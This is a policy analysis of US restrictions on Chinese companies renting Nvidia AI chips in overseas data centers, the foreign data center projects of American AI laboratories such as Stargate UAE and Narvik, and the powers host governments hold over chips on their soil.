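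Renting may also let the United States see what Chinese developers are doing. American intelligence agencies can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. This could be useful when the provider is American, as Oracle is, but Nscale is British and Datasection is Japanese. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent outside the United States because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home.

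The US government did not fully know how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas. A US agency was still mapping these rentals as late as August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cloud companies knew who their own customers were, but the government did not necessarily have that information.

American companies also earn money from the rentals. Tencent's reported lease would bring Oracle about $1.4 billion a year. But while chips are scarce, Oracle can probably find another customer, and Nvidia can sell to someone else. Losing the rental income would be more serious in a glut, which some investors fear. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

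Nvidia argues that broad access to American computing power keeps foreign developers in the American ecosystem. By this reasoning, a Chinese engineer who can rent a B200 has less reason to learn to train models on Huawei's chips. Tan warns that a cut-off could prompt Beijing to speed up its efforts to replace American chips.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because Beijing was already pressing companies to use domestic chips, and Chinese chipmakers cannot quickly make many more of them. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, puts the performance of two leading Chinese chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, at about 55% to 75% below that of the H100. AI chip designers must also compete with phone and car chip companies for limited capacity at SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer. A cut-off would therefore raise demand for Chinese chips much faster than supply.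 In the long term, a cut-off may have a bigger effect on software, since developers with no alternative would have to fix the bugs that now make it hard to train models on Chinese chips.

### How well would the leverage work?

The United States had hardly tested its leverage before November 2026. BIS could have limited remote use by attaching conditions to chip export licences, but Tan wrote in May 2026 that BIS had not used this power. The November rule has so far mainly stopped providers from getting new chips, and has not yet ended the big existing rentals.

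A provider can close a customer's account very quickly, and BIS can also act fast, as it did in November. But BIS gave existing rentals another 90 days, which is enough time for a lot of training. If Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan ran throughout that period, they would supply about 74 million H100-hours, or 26 times what DeepSeek reported using for V3.

A developer can quickly copy a finished model home to China. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and a steady 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in under half an hour. Cutting off the chips, even without warning, would not take away any model the developer had already copied.

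What a developer would lose depends on what it was using the chips for.

| Use of the rented chips | What the developer keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Training, finished | The model, if it has copied the weights home | Nothing from that run |
| Training, unfinished | The last copy of the weights it saved elsewhere | Time, until it finds other chips |
| Experiments for the next model | The results so far | Speed in developing later models |
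| Inference for users abroad | The model | Service to those users, unless other chips can take over |

For training, then, cutting off rented chips gives the United States leverage over a company's next model. If Moonshot lost its offshore chips, for example, it might show little effect for half a year, roughly the current gap between its major releases, and then fall steadily further behind. The threat of a cutoff could be useful in trade talks that last for months, but it would be almost useless in a sudden military crisis, when the worry would be about models already in China.

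If the United States cut off chips rented for inference, the effect would be immediate, but it would fall mostly on the developer's foreign customers. Chinese ministries and companies could keep using the same model on chips in China. The threat to China as a whole is therefore much smaller, although a cut-off would hurt a company such as MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad.

If the United States had waited another year to cut off rented chips, China would have lost a larger share of its compute. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips provide 23% of China's compute in 2026 and could provide 32% by 2027. But Chinese developers would also have had another year to train models on those chips, and they would have kept those models. Waiting makes sense only if the United States expects to need the leverage of a cut-off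 much more later than it does now.

Tan's claim that the United States can act only once is too strong. BIS can license one tenant and refuse another, or license a rental for a limited time, and it can revise those decisions as relations change. But it can surprise Chinese companies only once. Any Chinese company that signs a five-year lease now has to allow for the chance of losing it in the second year.

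Tan also points out that a cut-off could increase American leverage over chip sales. If Chinese companies can rent B200s in Malaysia, permission to buy the weaker H200 is not worth much to Beijing. Without the rentals, that permission would be worth more in a negotiation. This works only if the United States is willing to approve the sales when it gets what it wants.

Chinese retaliation is the most serious risk of a cut-off, and probably the hardest to predict. In 2025, after the United States extended its export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, China imposed sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets and electronics. Both governments then withdrew their measures under a one-year truce. American tariffs were also part of that dispute, so a chip rule alone might not provoke the same response. But China makes 93%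 of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and American weapons manufacturers need them.

If the United States wanted to keep some leverage at the lowest risk, it would allow Chinese companies to rent chips for inference and refuse large rentals for training. BIS could do roughly that through its case-by-case licences, but only if providers could tell it who was using the chips and for what.

### What enforcement requires

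The November rule requires "know-your-customer" checks, which banks have long used against money laundering. In these checks, a company finds out who its customer is and who owns or controls it. The name on the contract may not be enough, as ByteDance's rental through Spring showed, and the customer may be a reseller with customers of its own. A provider therefore needs to know who will end up using the chips, and to check again when the ownership or use changes.

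These checks would be very burdensome if they applied to everyone who rents a server, but the rule's threshold equals about 760 H100s, which would cost about $19 million a year to rent at $2.80 per chip-hour. A company with a customer that large can afford to check who owns it, and lenders often do so already. Tan suggests starting with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and auditing anyone who rents more than a certain amount of compute.

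It is harder to tell what the customer is doing. A provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long without reading its data. Pre-training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, whereas the load from a chatbot rises and falls with its users. But developers now also train models by having them practice a task many times, and much of that work is inference. So the provider would need to combine its measurements with what the customer tells it, and perhaps with an audit.

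Such monitoring hurts cloud companies' business, because they promise their customers privacy. Tan mentions a simpler approach of restricting access only to the most powerful chips, which ordinary services such as storage and video streaming don't need. This would spare many harmless customers from scrutiny, but it would not separate training from inference, since both use powerful chips.

BIS also has to rely on companies outside the United States to do most of the checking. Tan notes that the Government Accountability Office has found BIS already stretched by its work on physical exports. BIS can't inspect every data center in Johor, but it can threaten an operator's future chip supply. The rule also puts pressure on governments. According to Stan, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

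Foreign operators could respond by using fewer American chips, as Tan warns. For now they have few alternatives, because Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand at home.

Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Tan had predicted that a rule covering only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to consider American ones. This might have advantages for the United States, since American authorities could watch and shut down a site in Virginia far more easily than one in Malaysia, though they still could not recover a model that had already been sent abroad.

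### The first effects of the November rule

Suppliers went further than the rule required. An industry insider quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* said Nvidia had told its partners, including Dell and Supermicro, that it was temporarily suspending server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Nanos and colleagues add that Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order.

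Some Nvidia sellers reportedly refused to supply any neocloud that would rent even part of the new capacity to Chinese companies, which is stricter than both Nvidia's own limit and the rule itself. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report based on two unnamed people.

If this refusal spreads, a licence from BIS may not be enough to keep a rental business going. The leverage argument would also be weaker, because Washington can offer Beijing more licences in a negotiation but cannot so easily promise that private sellers will again risk supplying companies that rent chips to Chinese customers.

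Operators who had counted on Chinese tenants began looking for American ones. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, said that neoclouds in the Asia-Pacific region had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". Jain would not name the sellers or the buyers. Others were trying to sell the hardware itself. Stan reports that thousands of B300s went on the market after the rule took effect.

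Rental prices fell, but the rule was not the only cause. On Liquid Compute's index, the price of a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. Jain said it had already been falling in October, before the rule existed. Ornn's index showed a drop of 24% since the middle of October. Parekh says the market was also under pressure from SpaceX, which had cut its prices for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%, and from Anthropic, which had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s.

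A B300 still cost 58% more to rent in late November than a year earlier, so an operator that lost a Chinese tenant could probably find a replacement at a good price. Location might matter more than price, because an American laboratory may not want a cluster planned around a particular Chinese customer's needs.

SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is nearly twice the value of Tencent's five-year lease with Oracle. Some of this business may not be lost permanently, because the delayed deals could still go ahead if BIS grants licences.

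Lenders became more cautious too. Yicai Global reports that when a company with a Malaysian data center and many Chinese clients tried to extend its loans, its lenders delayed the decision while they carried out checks. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the data center capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through its owners or tenants. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese, which is very unlikely. Southeast Asian banks have provided 31% of the region's $48 billion in syndicated data center loans since 2023, more than European or Chinese banks. Lenders in the region will therefore bear much of the loss if Chinese tenants leave and nobody replaces them.

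### How Chinese companies and Beijing responded

Chinese companies appear to be turning to domestic hardware, though not because they prefer it. The insider quoted by Yicai Global expects them to build new computing centers with Chinese servers in 2027, even if this is slower and less profitable, because no major internet company dares to fall behind.

SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may start to train at home and run inference abroad, the reverse of what Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly doing in 2025. Inference fits more easily into rentals small enough to need no data center licence. But training at home requires strong chips, and many of those in China are there illegally. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. If a cut-off increased smuggling, the United States would earn less than it would from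 renting and have no leverage over the smuggled chips.

Beijing first responded with statements. On 17 November the Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*). The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. It said China would take unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*).

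The United States and China still have time to bargain. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds write that the United States could make deals with China over technology controls or enforce those controls robustly, but they think a middle path is more likely. Garcia Herrero expects the outcome to depend on talks before the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. The deadline for licensing existing rentals comes more than five weeks later, so the United States could still offer some of those licences in exchange for rare earths.

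## What do American AI laboratories run in data centers abroad?

In November 2026, the best-known foreign sites planned for American AI laboratories supplied little or no computing power. OpenAI's data center in the United Arab Emirates was unfinished, Microsoft had taken the Norwegian capacity meant for OpenAI, and the state of xAI's Saudi project was unclear. Laboratories serve users from ordinary cloud data centers in many countries, but the five largest known AI data centers are all in the United States.

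The table includes one American site, in West Virginia, because the British company Nscale owns it and people often mistake it for a foreign site.

| Site | Owner and operator | American user | Power | Chips | State in late 2026 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 (UAE) builds it and probably owns the chips; OpenAI and Oracle to operate it | OpenAI | 1,000 MW planned, 0 MW confirmed running | Nvidia; about 253,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase | First 200 MW due in December | Local customers; training undisclosed |
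| Narvik, Norway | Nscale | Microsoft, and OpenAI through Microsoft | 230 MW planned; running power undisclosed | Over 30,000 Nvidia Rubins from 2027, plus an earlier order | Under construction; OpenAI never signed a direct lease | European customers; training undisclosed |
| Stargate UK | Nscale | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Nvidia | Paused in April | Undisclosed |
| xAI and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | 500 MW planned, none confirmed running | Nvidia | Unclear | Undisclosed |
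| Other Humain capacity, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Unnamed | 50 MW planned | Nvidia | Announced in October | Undisclosed |
| West Virginia, United States | Nscale | Anthropic | About 460 MW planned | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Due from late 2027; not yet financed | Undisclosed |

### Stargate UAE

Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build AI data centers. Its first site outside the United States is in Abu Dhabi, where it is planning a 1-gigawatt cluster as the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus. Construction began in 2025, and the cluster will cost about $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

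G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Under the plan announced in May 2025, G42 builds the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. If so, OpenAI will be a tenant in Abu Dhabi much as ByteDance is in Norway, using another company's chips abroad.

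In its 18 November 2026 update, Epoch AI still estimated the site's running power at 0 MW. It expected two buildings with 200 MW to open in December and the full gigawatt to be running by January 2028. Both dates are uncertain because Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old and showed two partly finished buildings, and a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, was more than a year behind schedule. In September, G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

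Plans for the other 4 gigawatts have changed more. People familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE had begun rethinking the plans after Iranian attacks on the Gulf states, and would probably spread the later data centers around the country instead of building them all on one campus. Electricity supply could also limit the project. Zanon (2026) calculates in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

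Public statements about the site's purpose point mainly to inference. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the site would be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the world's most advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE. OpenAI also signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public-sector uses of its technology, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

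The first phase would still be large enough for serious training. Its 253,000 H100-equivalents could in theory repeat the training run of DeepSeek's V3 model in about half a day, at the efficiency DeepSeek reported. But OpenAI already uses a site in Abilene, Texas, with four times as much computing power, so it has little reason to move its most important training runs to Abu Dhabi.

### What the UAE received and what it promised

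The U.S. and UAE governments have published only the outline of their agreement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a new framework between the governments, called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, and a consortium of G42 and American companies. Details about chips come mostly from the press.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth of them, or 100,000, would go to G42, and the rest to American companies building data centers in the country. The American companies' 80% is a share of the UAE's chip imports, so it doesn't show how Stargate UAE will divide its computing power. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE and rents them to OpenAI, an American laboratory will be using chips from G42's share. An American cloud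 company could also use chips from its own share to serve Emirati ministries.

Epoch AI also gives the 100,000 figure in its account of the site, as the number of chips that G42, Oracle or both can reportedly acquire each year. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, 100,000 B300s would provide about 250,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects in the first 200 MW. The remaining 800 MW would need another 1.77 million, which would take about seven years to acquire at 100,000 B300s a year. Finishing by early 2028 therefore depends on much more powerful chips, a bigger allocation, or American companies bringing in their own chips.

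In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports to G42 of the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which is less than the first phase needs. It made the approval conditional on strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish the details. The UAE had already agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to Reuters, and had promised to bring its protections against diversion closer to American rules. Outsiders can't judge how strict the conditions are without knowing, for example, who may enter the buildings or inspect the customer list.

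In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Matching the first gigawatt alone could require $30 billion to $38 billion, based on cost figures from Reuters and Epoch AI. Some of this money might have gone to the United States anyway. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was among Stargate's original funders in January 2025, four months before the agreement. Lee reports that funds in the region have also discussed joining a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion for OpenAI. That money would help the company but would not necessarily pay for an American data center.

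### How OpenAI's Norwegian site became Microsoft's

OpenAI announced a similar project in Narvik, in northern Norway, in July 2025. *Introducing Stargate Norway* set out plans for 230 MW, with a possible further 290 MW, and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale would build the site and own it equally with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. OpenAI called itself an "initial offtaker", meaning one of the first customers, but it had not signed a contract for the capacity.

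OpenAI and Nscale held talks over the Stargate Norway data center but did not reach an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 Vera Rubin chips there, the generation after Blackwell, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment at the site. The new chips are due from 2027. When Microsoft made the deal, Aker and Nscale had already folded their joint venture into Nscale, and Aker had become Nscale's largest shareholder.

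According to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was still going ahead with its plans in Norway and would work with Microsoft to get compute there, as it does in other countries. OpenAI would then be renting Norwegian compute from Microsoft, an American company that rents it from a British one. The number of Narvik chips OpenAI will use has not been disclosed.

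Construction is well behind the original plan. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that the contractor Hent has agreements to build three buildings totaling 100 MW and expects to finish in 2027. That makes 100,000 working chips by the end of 2026 look out of reach. Nscale has nevertheless raised $790 million of debt for Narvik, with Norway's state export credit agency among the lenders, according to *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (Stanciuc, 2026).

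*Microsoft Secures Former OpenAI "Stargate" Site in Norway for AI Infrastructure* (The Energy Mag, 2026) reports that Microsoft executive Jon Tinter said the expansion would help give European customers enough capacity for new AI work. This suggests that Microsoft will sell much of the capacity as a cloud service. Some of those customers may train their own models, and Tinter's remark doesn't rule out training by Microsoft or OpenAI.

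OpenAI also paused Stargate UK, another Nscale project, in April 2026, citing energy prices and regulation. Google will reportedly rent the London capacity that OpenAI left, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. By then, OpenAI had cut its planned infrastructure spending from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion by 2030.

OpenAI was also changing its plans in the United States, so these changes don't necessarily show a retreat from building abroad. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* recounts that OpenAI had meant to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts and then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft became a partner in a 900 MW site next door. In both Texas and Norway, Microsoft moved in where OpenAI had planned to expand.

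### xAI and Humain in Saudi Arabia

In November 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, announced a plan to build a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia with Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. The data center would have 40% of the power of SpaceXAI's largest American site. It is unclear whether the two companies have chosen a location or begun building, or how they intend to use the data center.

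By September 2026, Humain and the developer DataVolt had started building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt data center campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts in all and says the war with Iran has not delayed it, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. It was also seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, a small part of what 6 gigawatts would cost at Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt.

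The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) comes closest to confirming an American tenant. It reports that 50 of the 84 MW are for an American customer that Humain did not name. The customer could be xAI, but Humain also deals with other American companies, so counting the 50 MW as the start of xAI's project would be a guess.

### Nscale's British company and American sites

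Anthropic's contract is the largest in Nscale's order book, but the chips will be in West Virginia, so it isn't offshore compute. The agreement covers about 460 MW, roughly a third of the first phase of Nscale's campus there, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. Nscale will install Vera Rubin chips in the first of three buildings, and they should start coming online in late 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for the site in March 2026 but withdrew over the summer.

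*Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from the company's prospectus, that Nscale's agreements with Anthropic are worth up to $44.6 billion and have no committed financing. Nscale's contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic together are worth up to $88.4 billion, which leaves about $43.8 billion for Microsoft. Only about $2.6 billion, or 2.5%, of the $103.4 billion in contracts that Nscale listed at the end of August was active, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026).

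Microsoft has contracts in several countries. SiliconANGLE reports that Nscale will host 300,000 Blackwell Ultra chips for Microsoft at four locations outside West Virginia. In 2025, the two companies named sites in Texas, Norway, Portugal and England, so only some of those chips will be abroad.

Microsoft withdrew as the main customer of Nscale's first British data center, in England, after several delays, according to Røise (2026), in *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale*. Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, gives the cause as a lack of electricity and adds, citing the Financial Times, that Microsoft also gave up an option to more than double its contract in Texas, worth tens of billions of dollars. Nscale's Chinese tenants, a small part of its order book, were using chips that already existed.

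### The ordinary clouds

The chips that American laboratories use abroad today are probably mostly in the hyperscalers' general cloud data centers, which get less attention than the Stargate sites. Amazon and Google offer Anthropic's Claude models in some of their foreign cloud regions, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. These chips run inference for customers, many of whom want quick answers or have to keep their data in a particular country. None of these companies publishes how many chips it uses for this.

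Microsoft has given unusually specific figures for the UAE. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that the company had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there and had US licences to send another 60,400. It was using the chips to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. The installed and licensed chips together would equal about 26,000 H100s, around 3% of the computing power at Microsoft's largest American site.

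Google owns more AI chips than anyone else in the world. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the total, but that figure includes chips in the United States as well as abroad. Google has announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India. Meta has run data centers in Sweden, Denmark, Ireland and Singapore for years, mainly for its social networks, and has not disclosed how much AI work they do.

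The best evidence on the scale of American operations abroad dates from 2025 and covers data centers in general, not only those used for AI. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for about $173 billion, or 48%, of the $360 billion total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the total value, although the researchers think this figure is too low because little information about projects in China is public.

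The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before any of the Stargate sites, and include clouds that host ordinary business software. The researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power because few operators had disclosed their chips. They found no operator for projects worth 36% of the total, so the American share could be higher than 48%. The figures show that American companies run a great deal of infrastructure abroad, but not how much of it runs AI models.

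### Capacity at home

The comparison is much clearer site by site. The American figures below are from Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, which estimates capacity from satellite images, permits and other public information. These figures count only the power that reaches the computers. Cooling and other equipment add another 20% to 50%.

| Site | Main user | Running power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
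| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | OpenAI | 0 MW (200 MW due in December) | 0 (253,000 due) |

The five American sites together have 4.4 gigawatts and nearly 4.9 million H100-equivalents. If the first phase in Abu Dhabi opens on time, it will have about 5% of their combined computing power and a quarter of Abilene's. SpaceXAI's Saudi plan also looks smaller next to the company's growth at home. Morales (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that the company was approaching 1.44 million AI chips in operation.

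The foreign share of OpenAI's computing power could be larger in 2028. Epoch AI projects 2.0 million H100-equivalents for Stargate UAE early that year. By the end of the year it expects 4.2 million at a site in Shackelford County, Texas, and 5.1 million in New Mexico, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. With Abilene at its present size, the four sites would total 12.3 million, about a sixth of it in the UAE. The true share is probably lower, because OpenAI has other American sites and also rents from Microsoft and CoreWeave, and because some of Stargate UAE's capacity may serve G42's customers.

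No comparable calculation is possible for the other laboratories. The 99 data centers on Epoch AI's list have a combined 15.7 gigawatts and are mostly in the United States, but the list concentrates on very large sites. A laboratory that answers users' requests on a few hundred servers in each of thirty countries would hardly appear on it.

### Does building abroad extend American capability or move it away?

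US officials have presented the Gulf agreements as an extension of American power. When the two governments announced the UAE campus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers and offer American-managed cloud services across the region. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that refusing to sell chips to the Gulf states would push them towards China.

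China was less likely to take America's place than Sacks suggested. Huawei makes only a few percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, and Chinese developers want all of it. Huawei could hardly have filled a gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi by 2028, but it might have supplied a smaller one, and a government that has built its services on one company's systems may be slow to switch.

Whether a foreign site adds to American capability also depends on whether chips or electricity are scarcer at home. A laboratory that has more chips than it can power in the United States can use the extra ones at a site in Abu Dhabi or Narvik. But if chips are the shortage, sending them abroad leaves fewer for American sites. Both have been scarce. New large sites can wait more than four years for an American grid connection, and SpaceXAI is building its own 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its chips fully online.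 In some foreign countries power is no easier to get, as Microsoft found in Britain.

Critics in the United States have worried more about who could get hold of the chips. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, objected in May 2025 that it was unclear how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep them from the Chinese government. Sacks replied to such concerns by saying that server racks are enormous and an inspector could count them. But counting the racks wouldn't reveal a Chinese customer using them over a network. The UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China addresses that risk only if someone checks who the customers are.

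Running a model abroad also means copying its weights there. To answer Emirati users from chips in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to keep a working copy of the model in a building that G42 built. A laboratory can encrypt the weights and limit who can log in, but the copy is still outside American territory, and losing control of it would matter more if the model were more capable.

Host governments want the sites for their own reasons. The UAE is trying to move its economy away from oil and hopes to become a center for AI. In Europe, supporters of these projects talk about "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that a country can run without depending on foreigners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Norwegian site would provide Europe with computing power located in Europe.

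Richardson and colleagues doubt that a local data center gives a country that much control. A government has authority over what happens on its territory, but the operator's home government can also make demands of the company. The United States and China both have laws that can force their companies to hand over data stored abroad. American operators therefore give Washington a way to regulate chips that have already left the country, which a limit on new exports can't do. That supports the officials' case, and it gives Norwegians or Emiratis good reason to doubt that hosting Microsoft or OpenAI makes their AI sovereign.

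For now, such sites add to American AI capability more than they move it abroad. The laboratories keep their largest known clusters in the United States, and the capacity they have confirmed abroad mostly serves customers. The first phase in Abu Dhabi would hold only a little over 1% of the AI computing power that existed worldwide at the end of 2025. But the full 5-gigawatt site would have more power than the five largest American sites have today. If the UAE filled it as densely as Epoch AI expects for the first gigawatt, it would hold about 10 million H100-equivalents.

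## What power does the host country have over the chips on its soil?

A government with foreign AI chips on its territory can shut them off much more easily than it can use them. It controls the land, electricity and water, and it can send in the police. It usually doesn't control the software, the spare parts, the next delivery of chips or the tenant's models. Since November 2026 a large rental to a Chinese company has needed a US licence, so either the host or the United States can end it.

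### What a host government can do

The table lists a host's main powers and whether any government has used them on data centers that hold AI chips.

| Power | Has a government used it? | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse permission to build | Yes | Singapore; Johor, Malaysia |
| Limit electricity or water | Yes, for planned sites | Johor |
| Reserve capacity for local users | Only by agreement | United Arab Emirates |
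| Demand a tenant's data or model under local law | No public case involving a model | None known |
| Control the re-export of chips | Yes | Malaysia |
| Keep out a particular tenant | Yes, by advising operators | Malaysia |
| Seize or close a working site | No public case | None known |

The cheapest option for a host country is to refuse permission for a data center, because nobody has yet spent much money on the site. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 to save land and power, and has since allowed only small amounts of new capacity. In August 2026 it released a quota of 200 megawatts, far less than companies had applied for, according to Huxiu's *柔佛数据中心在运容量亚太第一，承接新加坡溢出需求* (2026). Much of the demand moved to neighboring Malaysia.

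Reserving capacity for local users takes more bargaining. The UAE negotiated a fifth of its planned chip imports for G42 before the chips arrived. When OpenAI announced its Norwegian site in 2025, the partners promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access, but OpenAI never signed a lease and Microsoft took the capacity.

The host country's courts can order a data center operator to hand over data, as courts do in ordinary criminal cases. There is no public case of a government getting a foreign developer's model that way.

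The closest thing to a seizure happened in another part of the chip industry, when the Dutch government issued an order in autumn 2025 taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November. A government that seized an American-owned data center would risk a similar response, because the United States could stop the supply of new AI chips to the whole country.

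### What a host cannot easily do

If a government seized a site, the chips would still work. The government's engineers could wipe the servers, install freely available software and run an open model such as DeepSeek's. Keeping a large cluster running would be harder. On Meta's 100,000 chips, something broke every 18 minutes. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 2,304 chips like ByteDance's in Norway would have a failure about every 13 hours. Many failures need only a restart, but others need parts, which Nvidia and the server makers could refuse to send. The government would also need people who know how the owner wired and configured the cluster, and most of them work for the owner or its suppliers.

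The tenant's weights would be harder to get. A tenant that hears about a raid can delete them over the network within minutes, and the copies in the chips' memory disappear when the power goes off. It can also encrypt the copies on disk and keep the keys in its home country. Nvidia's main AI chips since the H100 have a mode that makes it much harder for the server's operator to read the data the chip is processing. An ordinary legal demand would give the tenant time to react, but a government could still get the weights if it prepared in secret and had help from insiders, because it would have physical access to the running machines.

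A host also can't replace a supplier that stops shipping. When Nvidia reportedly suspended server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in November 2026, none of the four had another source of comparable chips. Chen Jingwei, a data center expert who spoke to Yicai Global, expects operators in the region to look for customers outside China or try other hardware, including Chinese AI chips, which still need time to mature. Installed chips would keep running but would be well behind the newest ones within a few years.

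### How Johor became a data center hub

Malaysia has used more of these powers than most hosts, and it has a lot to lose. Its data centers, whose main hub is Johor, have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

Huxiu reports that land in Johor costs a fiftieth to a twentieth as much as in Singapore, and electricity about half as much. Builders with Chinese roots, such as DayOne and Bridge, can finish a data center in 8 to 12 months by assembling much of it in a factory, while Western competitors take 24 to 36 months. By mid-2026 Johor had 1,110 megawatts in operation and 602 under construction, and only 0.7% of the operating capacity was vacant. Estimates for Singapore range from just over 1,000 megawatts to almost 2,000, so it is unclear whether Johor has overtaken it.

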